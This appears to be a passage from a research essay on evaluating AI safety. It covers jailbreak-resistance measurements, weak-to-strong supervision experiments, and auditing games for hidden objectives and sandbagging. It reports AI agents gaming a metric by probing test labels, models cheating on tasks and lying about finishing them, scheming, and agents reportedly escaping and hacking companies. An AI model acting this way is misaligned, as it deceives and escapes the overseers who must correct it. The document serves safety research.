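Participants estimated that they took an average of 27 hours to find each of the four universal jailbreaks against the original design. The one against the second version took 100 hours. Testers spent about 1,736 hours on the production version and found only one high-risk jailbreak, which took 30 hours. The researchers also checked for excessive refusals, and the production version blocked 0.05% of real traffic.

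The production version has the lowest rate, but one jailbreak is too few to show that it is the strongest. If it were as breakable as the two-classifier version, 198,000 queries would produce at most one high-risk jailbreak about 48% of the time. Even at the original design's rate, this would happen about 12% of the time. The three newer versions together had eight high-risk jailbreaks in 993,000 queries, and chance alone would produce a gap this large in their favour only 4–5% of the time. They are probably better than the original, but we can't rank them against one another from this test.

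The rules also changed for the last two versions, when the researchers replaced four of the questions, gave participants sample questions with the grading criteria, and increased the rewards for universal jailbreaks. These changes probably helped the attackers, which makes the lower rates more impressive. The classifiers were also guarding different Claude models, although Cunningham and colleagues think this made little difference.

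The two-classifier version shows how the 3/*n* bound can mislead. Participants made 569,000 queries without finding a universal jailbreak, so the upper bound was about one success in 190,000 attempts. But experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for this version, using automated tools and substantial effort. The bound was calculated from the participants' attacks, so it had little bearing on what these experts could do.

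### Hours and dollars

Evaluators can avoid some of this difficulty by measuring how much effort it takes to break a safeguard. AISI, the British institute that also measured cheating, has its own experts attack leading models. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) compares two models released six months apart. For questions about biological misuse, an expert needed ten minutes to find a universal jailbreak for the first model and more than seven hours for the second, about 40 times as long. AISI found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested.

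A single timing is only a rough guide to a system's strength. *Conference Report* (1996), an account of a computer security meeting, describes an early experiment in which students tried to break into a system. The time between breaches appeared to follow an exponential distribution with an average of four hours, which means very short and very long times were both common. If AISI's timings vary in the same way, with one timing per model, the second model's true average could be anywhere from about the same as the first's to about 1,600 times as long (a 95% interval). Professional red-teamers are probably more consistent than students, which would narrow this range, but the factor of 40 is still uncertain.

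Protection also differs between subjects. Davies (2025) reports in *State of Jailbreaks* that breaking safeguards against biological misuse took about five hours, compared with ten minutes for other harmful content. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were about 15 times easier to break than closed ones. AISI also compared models' scores on a science test with their resistance to attacks from a public competition, and found that differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance. AISI attributes good protection mostly to the effort a company puts into it.

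More recently, The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported that AISI's red team got hacking advice from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT in about six hours. The earlier seven-hour result was for biology, which developers usually protect more heavily, so the two times don't show that safeguards had stopped improving.

FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm et al., 2026) measures effort in dollars instead. It estimates that an attacker trying random combinations would spend $58 to find a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, no attack succeeded, so the estimate of more than $14,000 is a statistical lower bound. All these prices assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's software, so they are more useful for comparing models than for predicting what a criminal would pay. An expert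 could also do much better than random search.

### The record for image classifiers

Researchers have been attacking image classifiers under the same rules for much longer. RobustBench keeps a public ranking for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. The attacker may change each colour value in an image by up to eight steps on a scale from 0 to 255, a change people usually can't see. A classifier's robust accuracy is the share of images it labels correctly under attack. An ordinary classifier with 94.78% accuracy on untouched images has a robust accuracy of zero.

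In August 2021, the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt and his research group organised a contest to forecast the best results on this benchmark and three others. Professional forecasters gave these predictions for June 2022:

| Benchmark | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 (recognising actions in video) | 73.0% | 75.3% |
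| CIFAR-10 under attack | 70.4% | 66.6% |

Robustness was the only one of the four benchmarks on which progress was slower than forecast. There was no progress at all, since the best classifier in June 2022 dated from March 2021, before the contest began. Steinhardt found this somewhat worrying because it suggested that capabilities were improving quickly and safety slowly. But one benchmark over one year is weak evidence of a general pattern. The robustness result was also within the range that the forecasters considered plausible, whereas the MATH and MMLU results were outside their 90% intervals.

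The record passed the forecast level in 2023, when one method reached 70.69% and another 71.07%. A method from 2024 raised it to 73.71%, which was still the record on RobustBench in April 2026. That was about seven percentage points higher than the record in March 2021. There may have been no new record since 2024 partly because many researchers have moved on to language models.

A perfect score is probably impossible. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024), which set the current record, predicts from results at several scales that robust accuracy will level off near 90%. From a small experiment, Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that human accuracy on the attacked images would also level off near 90%, because some of the changes are so large that the image no longer clearly shows the original object.

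Every score on the list could still fall, because the ranking uses a standard set of attacks called AutoAttack, and a better attack might fool the classifier on more images. The paper that introduced the benchmark, *RobustBench*, therefore invites outsiders to design attacks for particular defences. One method from June 2024 scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, which would be a record, but an attack adapted to it lowered the score to 73.10%. Several defences near the bottom come from papers at leading conferences, and two of these have robust accuracy below 0.3%.

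Mathematical proof is a partial exception to the asymmetry. One classifier on the list has been proved to label 32.24% of the images correctly under any change within the limit. It still labels 32.64% correctly under the best attack so far, so a better attack could lower that figure by at most 0.4 percentage points. However, it labels only 44.73% of untouched images correctly. Proofs also depend on their assumptions. *Fundamental Challenges in Cybersecurity* (2024) gives the example of seL4, the core of an operating system. One of its security properties had been mathematically verified, but a later attack called Spectre violated it by exploiting the processor, which the proof didn't cover. For language models, it is hard even to state what a proof should cover, because there is no equivalent of the eight-step limit for what a user might write.

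### How long a verdict lasts

Tests of language models' safeguards take between a few minutes and a few months, so developers can often get the answers before they have to decide on a release. FAR.AI published its July 2026 results within about two weeks of the tests. By contrast, answers about sparse autoencoders took 8 to 21 months.

A finding that a safeguard can be broken stays true until the system changes. The developer of a hosted model can repair the weakness, and testers then have to start again. Nobody can repair the copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

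A new attack can weaken the evidence that a safeguard holds, even if the system hasn't changed. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks for the best-defended systems. Earlier tests that hadn't used such a technique became much weaker evidence. FAR.AI's tests five months later also excluded automated searches that adapt to a model's replies, so the zeros for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol don't show whether those models would withstand such a search.

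Test results for one version of a model don't reliably carry over to the next. FAR.AI's expert found ten universal jailbreaks in biology for Grok 4.3 and none for Grok 4.5. But the newer model was no better in the other four areas, and random search found more universal jailbreaks for it overall. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol also have successors now, which need their own tests.

An outcome label for a safeguard needs a date, a model version and a level of effort. One usable label is "In July 2026, none of 1,000 random and 500 expert-chosen combinations was a universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5." It can still be used to score forecasts even if somebody breaks the model later. "Claude Fable 5 is robust" is not usable because it leaves out the date and the level of effort.

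## Questions about superhuman systems that resolve late or never

The tests so far all involved models that people can run today and switch off if something goes wrong. Alignment researchers also want to know how a superhuman system, one that outperforms the best human experts at nearly every task, would behave. Even a precise question about such a system can go unanswered for one of three reasons.

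### Three obstacles

A question may resolve late because the system it concerns does not exist yet. One example is whether a probe that detects lies in today's models will also detect them in a model that outperforms every human researcher. Researchers with access to such a model could tell it to lie about facts they know and check whether the probe detects the lies. That test might take an afternoon, but nobody has built the model, so for now researchers can only extrapolate from weaker ones.

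Other questions can't be tested decisively without risking a catastrophe. An example is whether a superhuman system that controlled a country's power grid and armed forces, and that nobody could switch off, would give up control when asked. The only direct way to find out is to hand over control. A simulation would be safe, but the system might recognise it and behave well for that reason.

An answer may also come after the decision it should inform. A cautious trial could safely settle whether a system that passes its release tests will still follow instructions after managing a company's finances for two years. But the developer has only weeks to decide whether to release the system, and will have replaced it several times by the time the trial ends.

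Once a superhuman system exists, researchers can try the probe on it, but they still can't safely test whether it would give up control. They may also have very little time to study it between the end of its training and its release.

### Safe feedback and direct feedback

Griffin's *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* (2026), a note for colleagues at AISI, describes a trade-off between how direct feedback is and how safe it is to obtain. Giving a new drug to patients shows directly whether it works, but if it is poisonous, the test kills them. Testing it on cells in a dish is safe, but a drug that works on cells may not work in people.

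Capabilities researchers can often move gradually from safe tests to direct ones. In Griffin's example, a developer that wants an AI system to make money could train it to increase the value of a virtual trading wallet, then a real one, and then a whole company by any legal means. Each step is closer to what the developer wants but risks more money and legal trouble. The risk grows smoothly, though, and even a reckless company could probably survive several failures at the last step and learn from them.

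Vaguer tasks can use the same feedback. A document about company culture and a research idea are both hard to score directly, but a good document should eventually raise profits, and a good idea should eventually raise benchmark scores. Griffin claims only that collecting this feedback is not dangerous in itself. Making AI more capable may still be unsafe, since the resulting system could be misaligned.

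A developer could safely train an AI system to produce alignment research that human reviewers rate highly, but this rewards the system for making its research look good. The direct test would be to deploy a superintelligence, see whether it causes a catastrophe and then correct it, which nobody could do. Griffin suspects that nothing in between is both reasonably safe and reasonably direct, so alignment may have no equivalent of the real trading wallet.

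The cheating rates in Gray Swan's Frontier Hazard Tracker and Anthropic's public test of its classifiers in February 2025 measure misbehaviour in current models fairly directly, and safely, because people can contain those models. Researchers still lack a safe way to test a system that people could not contain. Griffin leaves open how much can be learned about such a system from existing tests, and says the answer depends partly on how smoothly AI improves. Griffin also points out that comparing the speed of alignment and capabilities research is imprecise, because what matters is whether researchers have solved alignment for a given level of ability by the time AI systems reach it.

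### What a safety assessment has to estimate

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and others, 2026), by some of Griffin's colleagues, examines how researchers would combine the evidence from safe tests. It considers a developer whose AI agents help to align their own successors. Agent N and a team of human researchers study Agent N+1, then produce an overall safety assessment, which uses all the evidence to estimate the probability that Agent N+1 is not scheming (covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective). If that probability is high enough, the developer deploys Agent N+1, which then helps to assess Agent N+2.

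A developer's risk assessment of a model should show a low risk and also be calibrated. Nobody can check that calibration in the usual way, which is to compare forecasts with hundreds of outcomes. A developer releases only a few models a year, and when a model schemes successfully, nobody records that it did.

All the evidence comes from proxies, such as honesty tests, probes of a model's internal activity, and experiments on models deliberately trained to misbehave. Someone has to judge what each result implies about Agent N+1 in real use. Bowkis and colleagues argue that people have no clear criteria for making these judgements and make systematic errors in them. They compare such judgements with nineteenth-century physicists' belief in the aether, a substance that supposedly carried light. Physicists abandoned the idea after an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory of special relativity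 in 1905. Psychology, where hypotheses are harder to test, has been worse at correcting its mistakes. In alignment, researchers might not see a clear sign of an error until a scheming system has been deployed.

Using AI agents for the research may make errors harder to find. If developers train agents on human ratings, the agents learn to avoid the mistakes that reviewers notice but not the ones they miss. Agents may also make mistakes that no reviewer would think to look for, such as revealing a test's purpose to the model by naming a file "scheming_test.py". Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' reports that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible programming tasks and that GPT-5.5 lied about having finished such tasks in 29% of samples. These cases show that agents produce misleading work, but because people caught them, they don't show how often such work goes unnoticed.

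### Ten studies that share one assumption

Errors are especially dangerous when many studies share them. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide evidence that Agent N+1 is not scheming, but that all rely on one theory of how AI agents behave. If the theory is wrong, all ten papers could mislead in the same direction.

A simple calculation shows how much this can matter. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a new system is scheming. A system that isn't scheming passes every study, and a scheming one passes each study with probability ½. If the studies are independent, a schemer passes all ten with probability (½)¹⁰, or about 0.1%. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a system with ten passes is scheming is

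0.2 × 0.001 / (0.2 × 0.001 + 0.8) ≈ 0.024%

Now suppose all ten studies assume the system can't tell when someone is testing it, and there is a 10% chance that this assumption is false. If it is false, a schemer recognises every test and always passes. Its overall probability of passing all ten is then 0.9 × (½)¹⁰ + 0.1, or about 10.1%.

| Studies passed | Probability of scheming if the studies are independent | Probability of scheming if they share the assumption |
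|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 11.1% | 12.1% |
| 3 | 3.0% | 5.0% |
| 10 | 0.024% | 2.46% |
| 100 | practically 0 | 2.44% |

The shared assumption makes the risk after ten passes about 100 times as high as it would be if the studies were independent, and the ten studies provide only as much evidence as 3.3 independent ones. Another 90 studies that share the assumption would barely lower the risk, because 99% of what remains comes from the possibility that the assumption is false. One more study that doesn't depend on the assumption would halve the risk to 1.2%. These figures depend heavily on the 10% chance that the assumption is false. If that chance were 1%, the risk after ten passes would be 0.27%.

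Researchers may not know which assumptions their studies share. Agents with the same parameters and training data may make the same mistakes, and so may human reviewers. Checking pairs of studies for shared errors is not always enough. Suppose each of three studies has a 50% chance of being wrong, and any two are both wrong a quarter of the time, just as if they were independent. All three could still be wrong together a quarter of the time, rather than the eighth expected if all three were independent.

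A developer could base its assessment on a few key studies, but it would have to trust whoever selected them. Safety engineers sometimes draw a network showing how their pieces of evidence depend on one another. Bowkis and colleagues think this could help, although a network can include only the dependencies that someone has thought of. Their argument is mostly theoretical, and they do not measure how strongly the errors in real alignment studies are correlated.

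### Three ways to evaluate research

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith is more optimistic about much of alignment research. In *Can We Safely Automate Alignment Research?* (Carlsmith, 2025), he distinguishes work that people can judge by whether a number goes up, work that resembles normal science, and conceptual work, which people can judge only by thinking and arguing about it.

| How people judge the work | Capabilities research | Alignment research |
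|---|---|---|
| A number goes up | Benchmark scores, error in predicting text | Rates of sycophancy or reward hacking |
| Normal science | Choosing and interpreting experiments on training methods | Most interpretability, experiments on models trained to misbehave |
| Conceptual work | Little, apart from long-range plans | Theories of how AI could become dangerous, overall strategies, methods nobody can test yet |

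Carlsmith's categories depend on what tests are available, not on how abstract the ideas are. Relativity was a conceptual breakthrough, but he would not count it as conceptual work in his sense, because physicists could check its mathematics and predictions. Work can also change category. Researchers could once only argue about whether a model might fake good behaviour during training, but they can now run experiments on it.

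People have a good record of judging normal science, but in fields such as philosophy and futurism they keep disagreeing. Carlsmith is therefore most worried about the conceptual part of alignment. He is cautiously optimistic that experiments alone could produce an AI that does alignment research as well as the best human experts. Such an AI could help improve the methods for judging conceptual work. Companies also have commercial reasons to solve similar problems in other sciences, but the solutions might come too late for alignment.

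Carlsmith accepts that a safety assessment is partly conceptual, because someone has to combine many kinds of evidence into one estimate. Bowkis and colleagues worry about this step. Alignment researchers could get nearly all their experiments right and still have no test of the estimate used to decide whether to release a system.

### What a long lag costs

If a decision is T months away and each answer takes d months, researchers can fit in about T/d rounds of learning, each building on the last. Over 24 months, they could complete about 100 rounds of one-week experiments or four rounds of six-month replications. A question that takes two years to answer would allow only one round, and the answer would arrive just as they had to decide.

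Questions about sparse autoencoders each took 8 to 21 months to answer. At that pace, researchers can complete one to three rounds of research in two years.

Asking more questions in parallel gives researchers more answers, but no extra rounds in which to use them. Suppose researchers want to find the share of flawed training examples at which a model starts to deceive its users. They can run 100 experiments, each of which tests one share and gives a clear yes or no. If they run all 100 at once, at evenly spaced shares, they narrow the answer to 1/101 of the original range. If they run four rounds of 25, each round divides the remaining range by 26, so they narrow it to 1/26⁴, or about one part in 457,000. Real experiments are noisier, but they too are more useful when earlier results can guide later ones. Parallel studies can also share a mistake that researchers may not discover until the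 round is over.

AI could shorten many lags, but it could also bring the decision closer. If all research became twice as fast, T and d would both halve, and the number of rounds would stay the same. But a two-year trial of a system in real use would still take two years, so fewer such trials would fit before the decision. Capabilities researchers would lose little from this, because most of their answers come from computation.

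### How much time there may be

Forecasters disagree widely about T. In November 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, forecast that unless developers deliberately slowed down, AI would probably become good enough in 2027 that a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than on the best human researchers working without AI. It also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Its main evidence was an estimate by METR, an independent evaluator, that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past.

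In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gave about a 20% chance that AI would rapidly improve itself and surpass every human expert before 2029. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the AI Futures forecasters, put that chance above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. They disagree mainly about whether AI systems could keep speeding up AI research with a fixed supply of chips and data, which Erdil doubts.

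The table shows how many complete rounds would fit between December 2026 and several dates. July 2027 is the earliest date from the AI Futures Project's simple extrapolations.

| Time available | One-week experiments | Six-month replications | Two-year questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| To July 2027 (7 months) | 30 | 1 | 0 |
| To December 2027 (12 months) | 52 | 2 | 0 |
| To December 2028 (24 months) | 104 | 4 | 1 |
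| To 2040 (13 years) | about 680 | 26 | 6 |

The forecasts refer to different milestones, so the first and last rows exaggerate the disagreement, but the date still matters a great deal for slow questions. By Erdil's estimate, a two-year study that began now would have about an 80% chance of finishing before the kind of explosion he and Kokotajlo discussed, but by Kokotajlo's the chance would be less than 50%. The study could be worth starting on either view, but a developer shouldn't plan on having the answer in time.

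Forecasts can also change quickly. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (August 2026) wrote that their expectations had barely changed. Three months later, they moved their forecasts much earlier. They now estimated that AI was speeding up progress by an amount that even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of being reached by November. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with events and found that nearly everyone except the leaders of AI companies had expected slower progress than occurred. This is some reason to prefer the earlier dates, though the next 18 months might be different. Developers can also increase T by slowing down, as Lifland and colleagues urge.

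### The case for continuity

Today's evidence may be more relevant to superhuman systems than all this suggests. Developers will probably reach those systems through a series of models, each somewhat more capable than the last, and researchers can use each model to test their ideas about the next. A company that releases a model every three months gets eight of these chances in two years.

One worry about future models has become less pressing in this way. Some researchers thought that training a model on enough text might by itself give it harmful goals. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, and colleagues argued in early 2023 that this was unlikely. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Hubinger reports that evidence from much larger models, none of them superintelligent, has since supported this argument. He lowers his estimate of the probability from 5–10%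 to 1–5%.

The steps between models may also be getting smaller. A reader of Griffin's note replied that AI progress had been rapid but very continuous, and that more frequent releases had reduced the gap between one model and the next. For much of its training, a new model is less capable than its finished predecessor, so developers can use the predecessor to monitor it during this time and correct bad habits early.

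Failures so far have been survivable, and people have learned from them. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, 2026) reports that AI agents at OpenAI escaped onto the internet in May 2026 and began hacking other companies in July. The paper presents this as a warning, but the incident also gave developers evidence about how agents behave outside a test, without a disaster on the scale its writers fear.

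Current models also behave better than many theorists expected. *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?* argues that AI systems already largely try to do what people intend, and describes them as nice and somewhat naive. Hubinger, who is much more worried about the future, agrees that most current models are fairly well aligned. Geoffrey Irving, who co-wrote the paper on safety assessments, strongly disagreed with Eliezer Yudkowsky's view that current institutions cannot align superhuman systems, according to gustaf's *Transcript* (2026) of a debate in August.

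### What would have to stay the same

The step past human ability would be like earlier steps only if it were small enough for the previous model and its human overseers to follow. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) gives Go as a case where the step was too large. Within a year, AI went from never having won a match against a professional to never losing one to the best. Language models have taken longer to pass through the human range, and unlike Go programs, they learned much of what they know from human writing. Whether a trend looks steady depends on the units, so a steady trend doesn't show that the next step will be small. If the length of the tasks that a model can complete doubles with each release, the ratio between successive models stays the same while the difference in hours grows. Neither figure measures how hard it is to check the new model's work.

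People would also have to keep noticing failures. Bowkis and colleagues observe that current models often write down their intentions or deceive people in obvious ways. Hubinger similarly notes that the cases of misalignment researchers have found were all easy to verify. If a future system's work becomes too complex for reviewers to understand, a hidden failure could look exactly like success. Reviewers would then pass more releases without correcting the failure.

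The reasons for good behaviour would have to persist as training changes. Hubinger's greatest concern is reinforcement learning on long real-world tasks, such as running a business. These tasks reward a system for acquiring resources and influence, and developers had done little training of this kind when Hubinger wrote in 2025. Good behaviour in models with little of this training is weak evidence about models with a lot of it. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI with human feedback, also expects today's methods to become less reliable. In the interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he argued that better grading would help with the next few generations of models, but he thinks no single current approach has more than a 50% chance of letting people control a superintelligence.

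People would also have to be able to correct a failure after it happened. If Agent N is scheming and nobody knows, it could sabotage the research meant to align Agent N+1, and later agents could inherit the problem. If the assessment of each agent independently has a 5% chance of missing a problem this serious, the probability that ten in a row make no such error is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. Researchers would improve these odds if they caught some of the errors at later stages.

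Lastly, developers would need time to apply what they learned before the next step. In the OpenAI case, the first escapes happened in May, and the company made a partial disclosure about two months later, at the end of July. In August, outsiders learned that the incident had been much worse than the first announcements implied. Such a delay would matter more if a much more capable model arrived in the meantime.

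Developers can measure the time between releases, but they can't count failures that nobody notices. They can run experiments to estimate how many they would miss, in which people or weaker models oversee a stronger model on tasks where someone else knows the right answers.

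## Stand-in experiments with known answers

Nobody can yet test how well people would supervise a superhuman system, but researchers can build a smaller version of the problem whose answers they already know. Often a weak AI model stands in for the people and a stronger one for the superhuman system. Korznikov and colleagues did something similar in interpretability by making artificial data from features they had chosen. Most of these experiments take hours or weeks. How much they reveal about superhuman systems depends on whether the smaller problem resembles the real one in the ways that matter.

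### A weak model as the supervisor

If a superhuman system wrote a million lines of complicated code, the people rating it would make mistakes, and the system might learn to repeat them. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied this problem at OpenAI with an experiment in three steps:

1. They train a small model on correct answers. This weak supervisor then labels new examples and gets some of them wrong.
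2. They train a large model on the supervisor's labels.
3. They train another copy of the large model on correct answers. Its score is the ceiling, the best the large model could be expected to do.

They then calculate the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (trained strong model − weak supervisor) / (strong model's ceiling − weak supervisor)

If the supervisor scores 60%, the strong model trained on its labels scores 75%, and the ceiling is 80%, the PGR is (75 − 60)/(80 − 60) = 0.75. A strong model that does no better than its supervisor has a PGR of 0, and one that reaches the ceiling has a PGR of 1. Chen and colleagues' measure for alignment methods is similar, but it uses a perfect score in place of the ceiling. In the example above, a model with a PGR of 1 would still get a fifth of the questions wrong.

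The PGR is noisy when the gap is small. With 500 test questions, a score of 75% has a standard error of about two percentage points. That is a tenth of the gap in this example, but half of a four-point gap.

Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family whose training compute varied by a factor of about ten million. On 22 language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap when its supervisor was about as good as GPT-2. Large models can outdo their supervisors because they already know a lot about the task, so the labels only have to show them what to do. With the smallest supervisor, the strong model recovered about a quarter of the gap, but this rose to nearly 80% when the researchers also rewarded it for staying confident in its own predictions where they conflicted with the labels.

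The results were worse on a task closer to alignment, predicting which of several chatbot replies a person would prefer. Developers use models trained on this task, called reward models, to score a chatbot's answers during its training. The strong models usually recovered only about 10% of the gap. On chess puzzles, the PGR was close to zero with the smallest supervisors. It improved when the researchers used a chain of models, each supervising a somewhat larger one, but the chain helped little on the language tasks and not at all with the chatbot replies.

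This design measures how much of the gap a training method recovers for a particular pair of models on a particular task. Nobody has to label anything, so researchers can try many methods quickly. But they can't calculate the PGR for a task that only a superhuman system can do, because the third step requires correct answers. They have to choose a method using tasks they can check and assume it will also work on tasks they can't.

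### AI agents optimise the PGR

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues had AI agents search for methods with a high PGR. The weak supervisor had half a billion parameters and the strong model four billion, so a training run took less than two hours. The task was again to predict which chatbot replies people prefer. Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23 at best. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 within five days, which took 800 hours of agent time and cost about $18,000.

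This comparison is hard to interpret because the agents had the advantage of being able to invent new methods and submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that unlimited submissions effectively turned the test set into part of the development data. Even so, some of the methods are sensible. One, with a PGR of 0.75, scored each training example partly by whether the strong model's internal activity grouped it with others that had the same label, then discarded the lowest-scoring half.

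The agents also found ways to get a high PGR without solving the problem. On mathematics questions, one noticed that the most common answer was usually correct, so it ignored the supervisor and had the strong model choose that answer. On programming questions, where the strong model was supposed to judge whether a program was correct, agents ran the programs instead. Some changed one prediction at a time and worked out the correct label from whether the score went up. None of the researchers had predicted these tricks. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the project, reports that the team detected and disqualified such entries.

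The usual precautions did not solve the problem. Limiting submissions stopped the cheating only when the limit was around ten in hundreds of hours of work. Wen and colleagues had also set aside questions of a different kind, such as harder programming problems, to check that methods would generalise, but shortcuts in the mathematics and programming data worked on these questions too. Wen and colleagues recommend testing methods on entirely new datasets.

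When they did this with two of the methods found on chatbot replies, the better one had a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on programming, which was still about double the human result. The other reached 0.75 on mathematics but made the strong model worse at programming. The researchers also took a method that had a PGR of 0.78 on one pair of small models and tried it on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's normal training system. It improved the score by half a point, which could easily have been chance. They suspect that they used too crude a way of finding out what Sonnet 4 already knew, and one failed trial doesn't rule out the other methods. But it does show that a PGR of 0.78 on those small models is a poor guide to what will happen on a commercial one.

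### Whether weak models make human mistakes

Applying these results to superhuman systems assumes that they would treat human mistakes much as today's strong models treat a weak model's mistakes. Burns and colleagues give a reason to doubt this. Future systems will probably have learned from a huge amount of human writing, so they may be very good at predicting what a person would say, including the mistakes. The strong models in the experiments had no comparable practice at imitating GPT-2, and larger models copied their supervisor's errors less.

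The researchers gave the supervisors different kinds of artificial errors, and the strong models did better when the errors were hard to imitate. This suggests that ordinary training on human labels would work less well for a system that finds human errors easy to imitate. Rewarding the strong models for confidence still helped when the errors were easy to imitate, so the problem may be treatable.

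Burns and colleagues also worry that their strong models had seen people perform similar tasks during training. A superhuman system would not have seen anyone perform superhuman tasks, so its knowledge of them might be harder to bring out. As a partial answer, they took an image model that had learned without labels and trained it on labels from AlexNet, a much weaker classifier from 2012, and it became considerably more accurate than AlexNet. They say their design removes one major difference from the superhuman case, and they propose further checks, such as having eight-year-olds supervise today's best models.

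More data would not necessarily help. If the supervisor makes systematic mistakes, a model trained on enough of its labels should eventually learn to copy them perfectly, and the PGR would fall to zero. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion using a mathematical framework in which training on biased labels does not in general converge on the right answer. *Trust Functions* (2026) describes a possible remedy, a small network that uses a model's internal activity to decide which weak labels to trust. The network still has to learn what a trustworthy label looks like, and human mistakes about superhuman work may differ from the mistakes it was trained on.

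### Hiding an objective for investigators to find

In an auditing game, one team trains a flaw into a model and tests whether investigators who don't know what the flaw is can find it. Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran one in 2025 and reported it in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. Their model's hidden objective was to get high scores from reward models, even when this made its answers worse for users.

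In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) describe how they built a model like this. They first trained it on invented documents about 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as a liking for chocolate in recipes and for unnecessary decimal places. They then trained it to exploit most of these biases, and finally to conceal that it was doing so.

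Four teams of people investigated the original model, and three found the objective. The game therefore shows whether particular investigators, with particular tools and limited time, can find a flaw known to be there. But one game gives only four results, and the teams can't play again once they know the answer.

Anthropic therefore built AI investigators, which can start afresh each time. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes one that could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. It solved the same game in 13% of runs. When another agent combined the findings of many parallel runs, the success rate rose to 42%. The team had used this game while developing the investigator, so the investigator might do worse on a new game.

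The 56 AuditBench models provide many more games. Each model has one of 14 hidden behaviours, trained in one of four ways. The developers tested an investigator running Claude Haiku 4.5 with each of 12 tools and with no tools. Each version investigated each model 16 times, making about 11,600 runs in all. The investigator made ten guesses at the end of a run, and the run counted as a success if at least one was correct.

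With ordinary chat alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. It had another model write the beginnings of many texts for the target model to continue, and the continuations often revealed the behaviour. Sparse autoencoders helped little overall, but there were exceptions. On one of the models with a hidden bias against AI regulation, they raised the number of successes from one to eight out of 16. Some tools made the results worse. One pushed the model's internal activity towards honesty, which often made it confess to faults it didn't have.

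### Whether planted flaws are easier to find

Developers want to find flaws that arose by accident. These games use planted flaws, so their results predict how well a real audit would do only if accidental flaws are about as hard to find. *AuditBench* warns that accidental flaws may be harder to find. Training a model on one narrow behaviour changes a small, recognisable part of its internal activity, whereas a flaw that develops over months of ordinary training might be spread more widely.

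Planted flaws also vary a lot in how hard they are to find. The average success rate across tools was 51.3% for the easiest AuditBench models to audit and 22.2% for the hardest, although both groups had the same 14 behaviours. Sheshadri and colleagues found a similar difference between their copy and the original model. One prompting technique had exposed information about the hidden objective in 11.4% of samples from the original but almost never worked on the copy.

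This variation makes it hard to interpret an audit that finds nothing. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a new model has a serious hidden flaw, and the investigators never raise a false alarm. On the easiest AuditBench models, the best tool succeeded 86.6% of the time. If accidental flaws are this easy to find, a clean audit lowers the chance of a flaw to

0.2 × 0.134 / (0.2 × 0.134 + 0.8) ≈ 3%

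If investigators would find only 22.2% of accidental flaws, the chance that a model has one is still about 16% after an audit finds nothing. Nobody knows which figure is closer to the truth for a future model.

Real audits do produce false alarms, and most of these games can't measure them because every model has a flaw. Two games included harmless models as well:

| Game | Models | Correct verdicts |
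|---|---|---|
| Sandbagging, without training the models | 2 flawed, 3 harmless | 1 of 5 |
| Sandbagging, with training allowed | the same five | 2 of 5 |
| Open sabotage | 3 flawed, 2 harmless | 5 of 5 |

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tested whether investigators could identify models that sandbag, meaning that they deliberately do worse on a test than they could, for example to hide a dangerous skill. In the first round, the investigators had 160 person-hours and wrongly accused all three harmless models, which their opponents had given odd habits as a distraction. In the second round, they had another 80 hours and could train the models. Training on one correct worked example restored the full performance of every sandbagger, but it also improved some harmless models, so the investigators still couldn't reliably tell sandbaggers from harmless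 models. A developer could still use this method to measure a model's true abilities without first deciding whether it is sandbagging.

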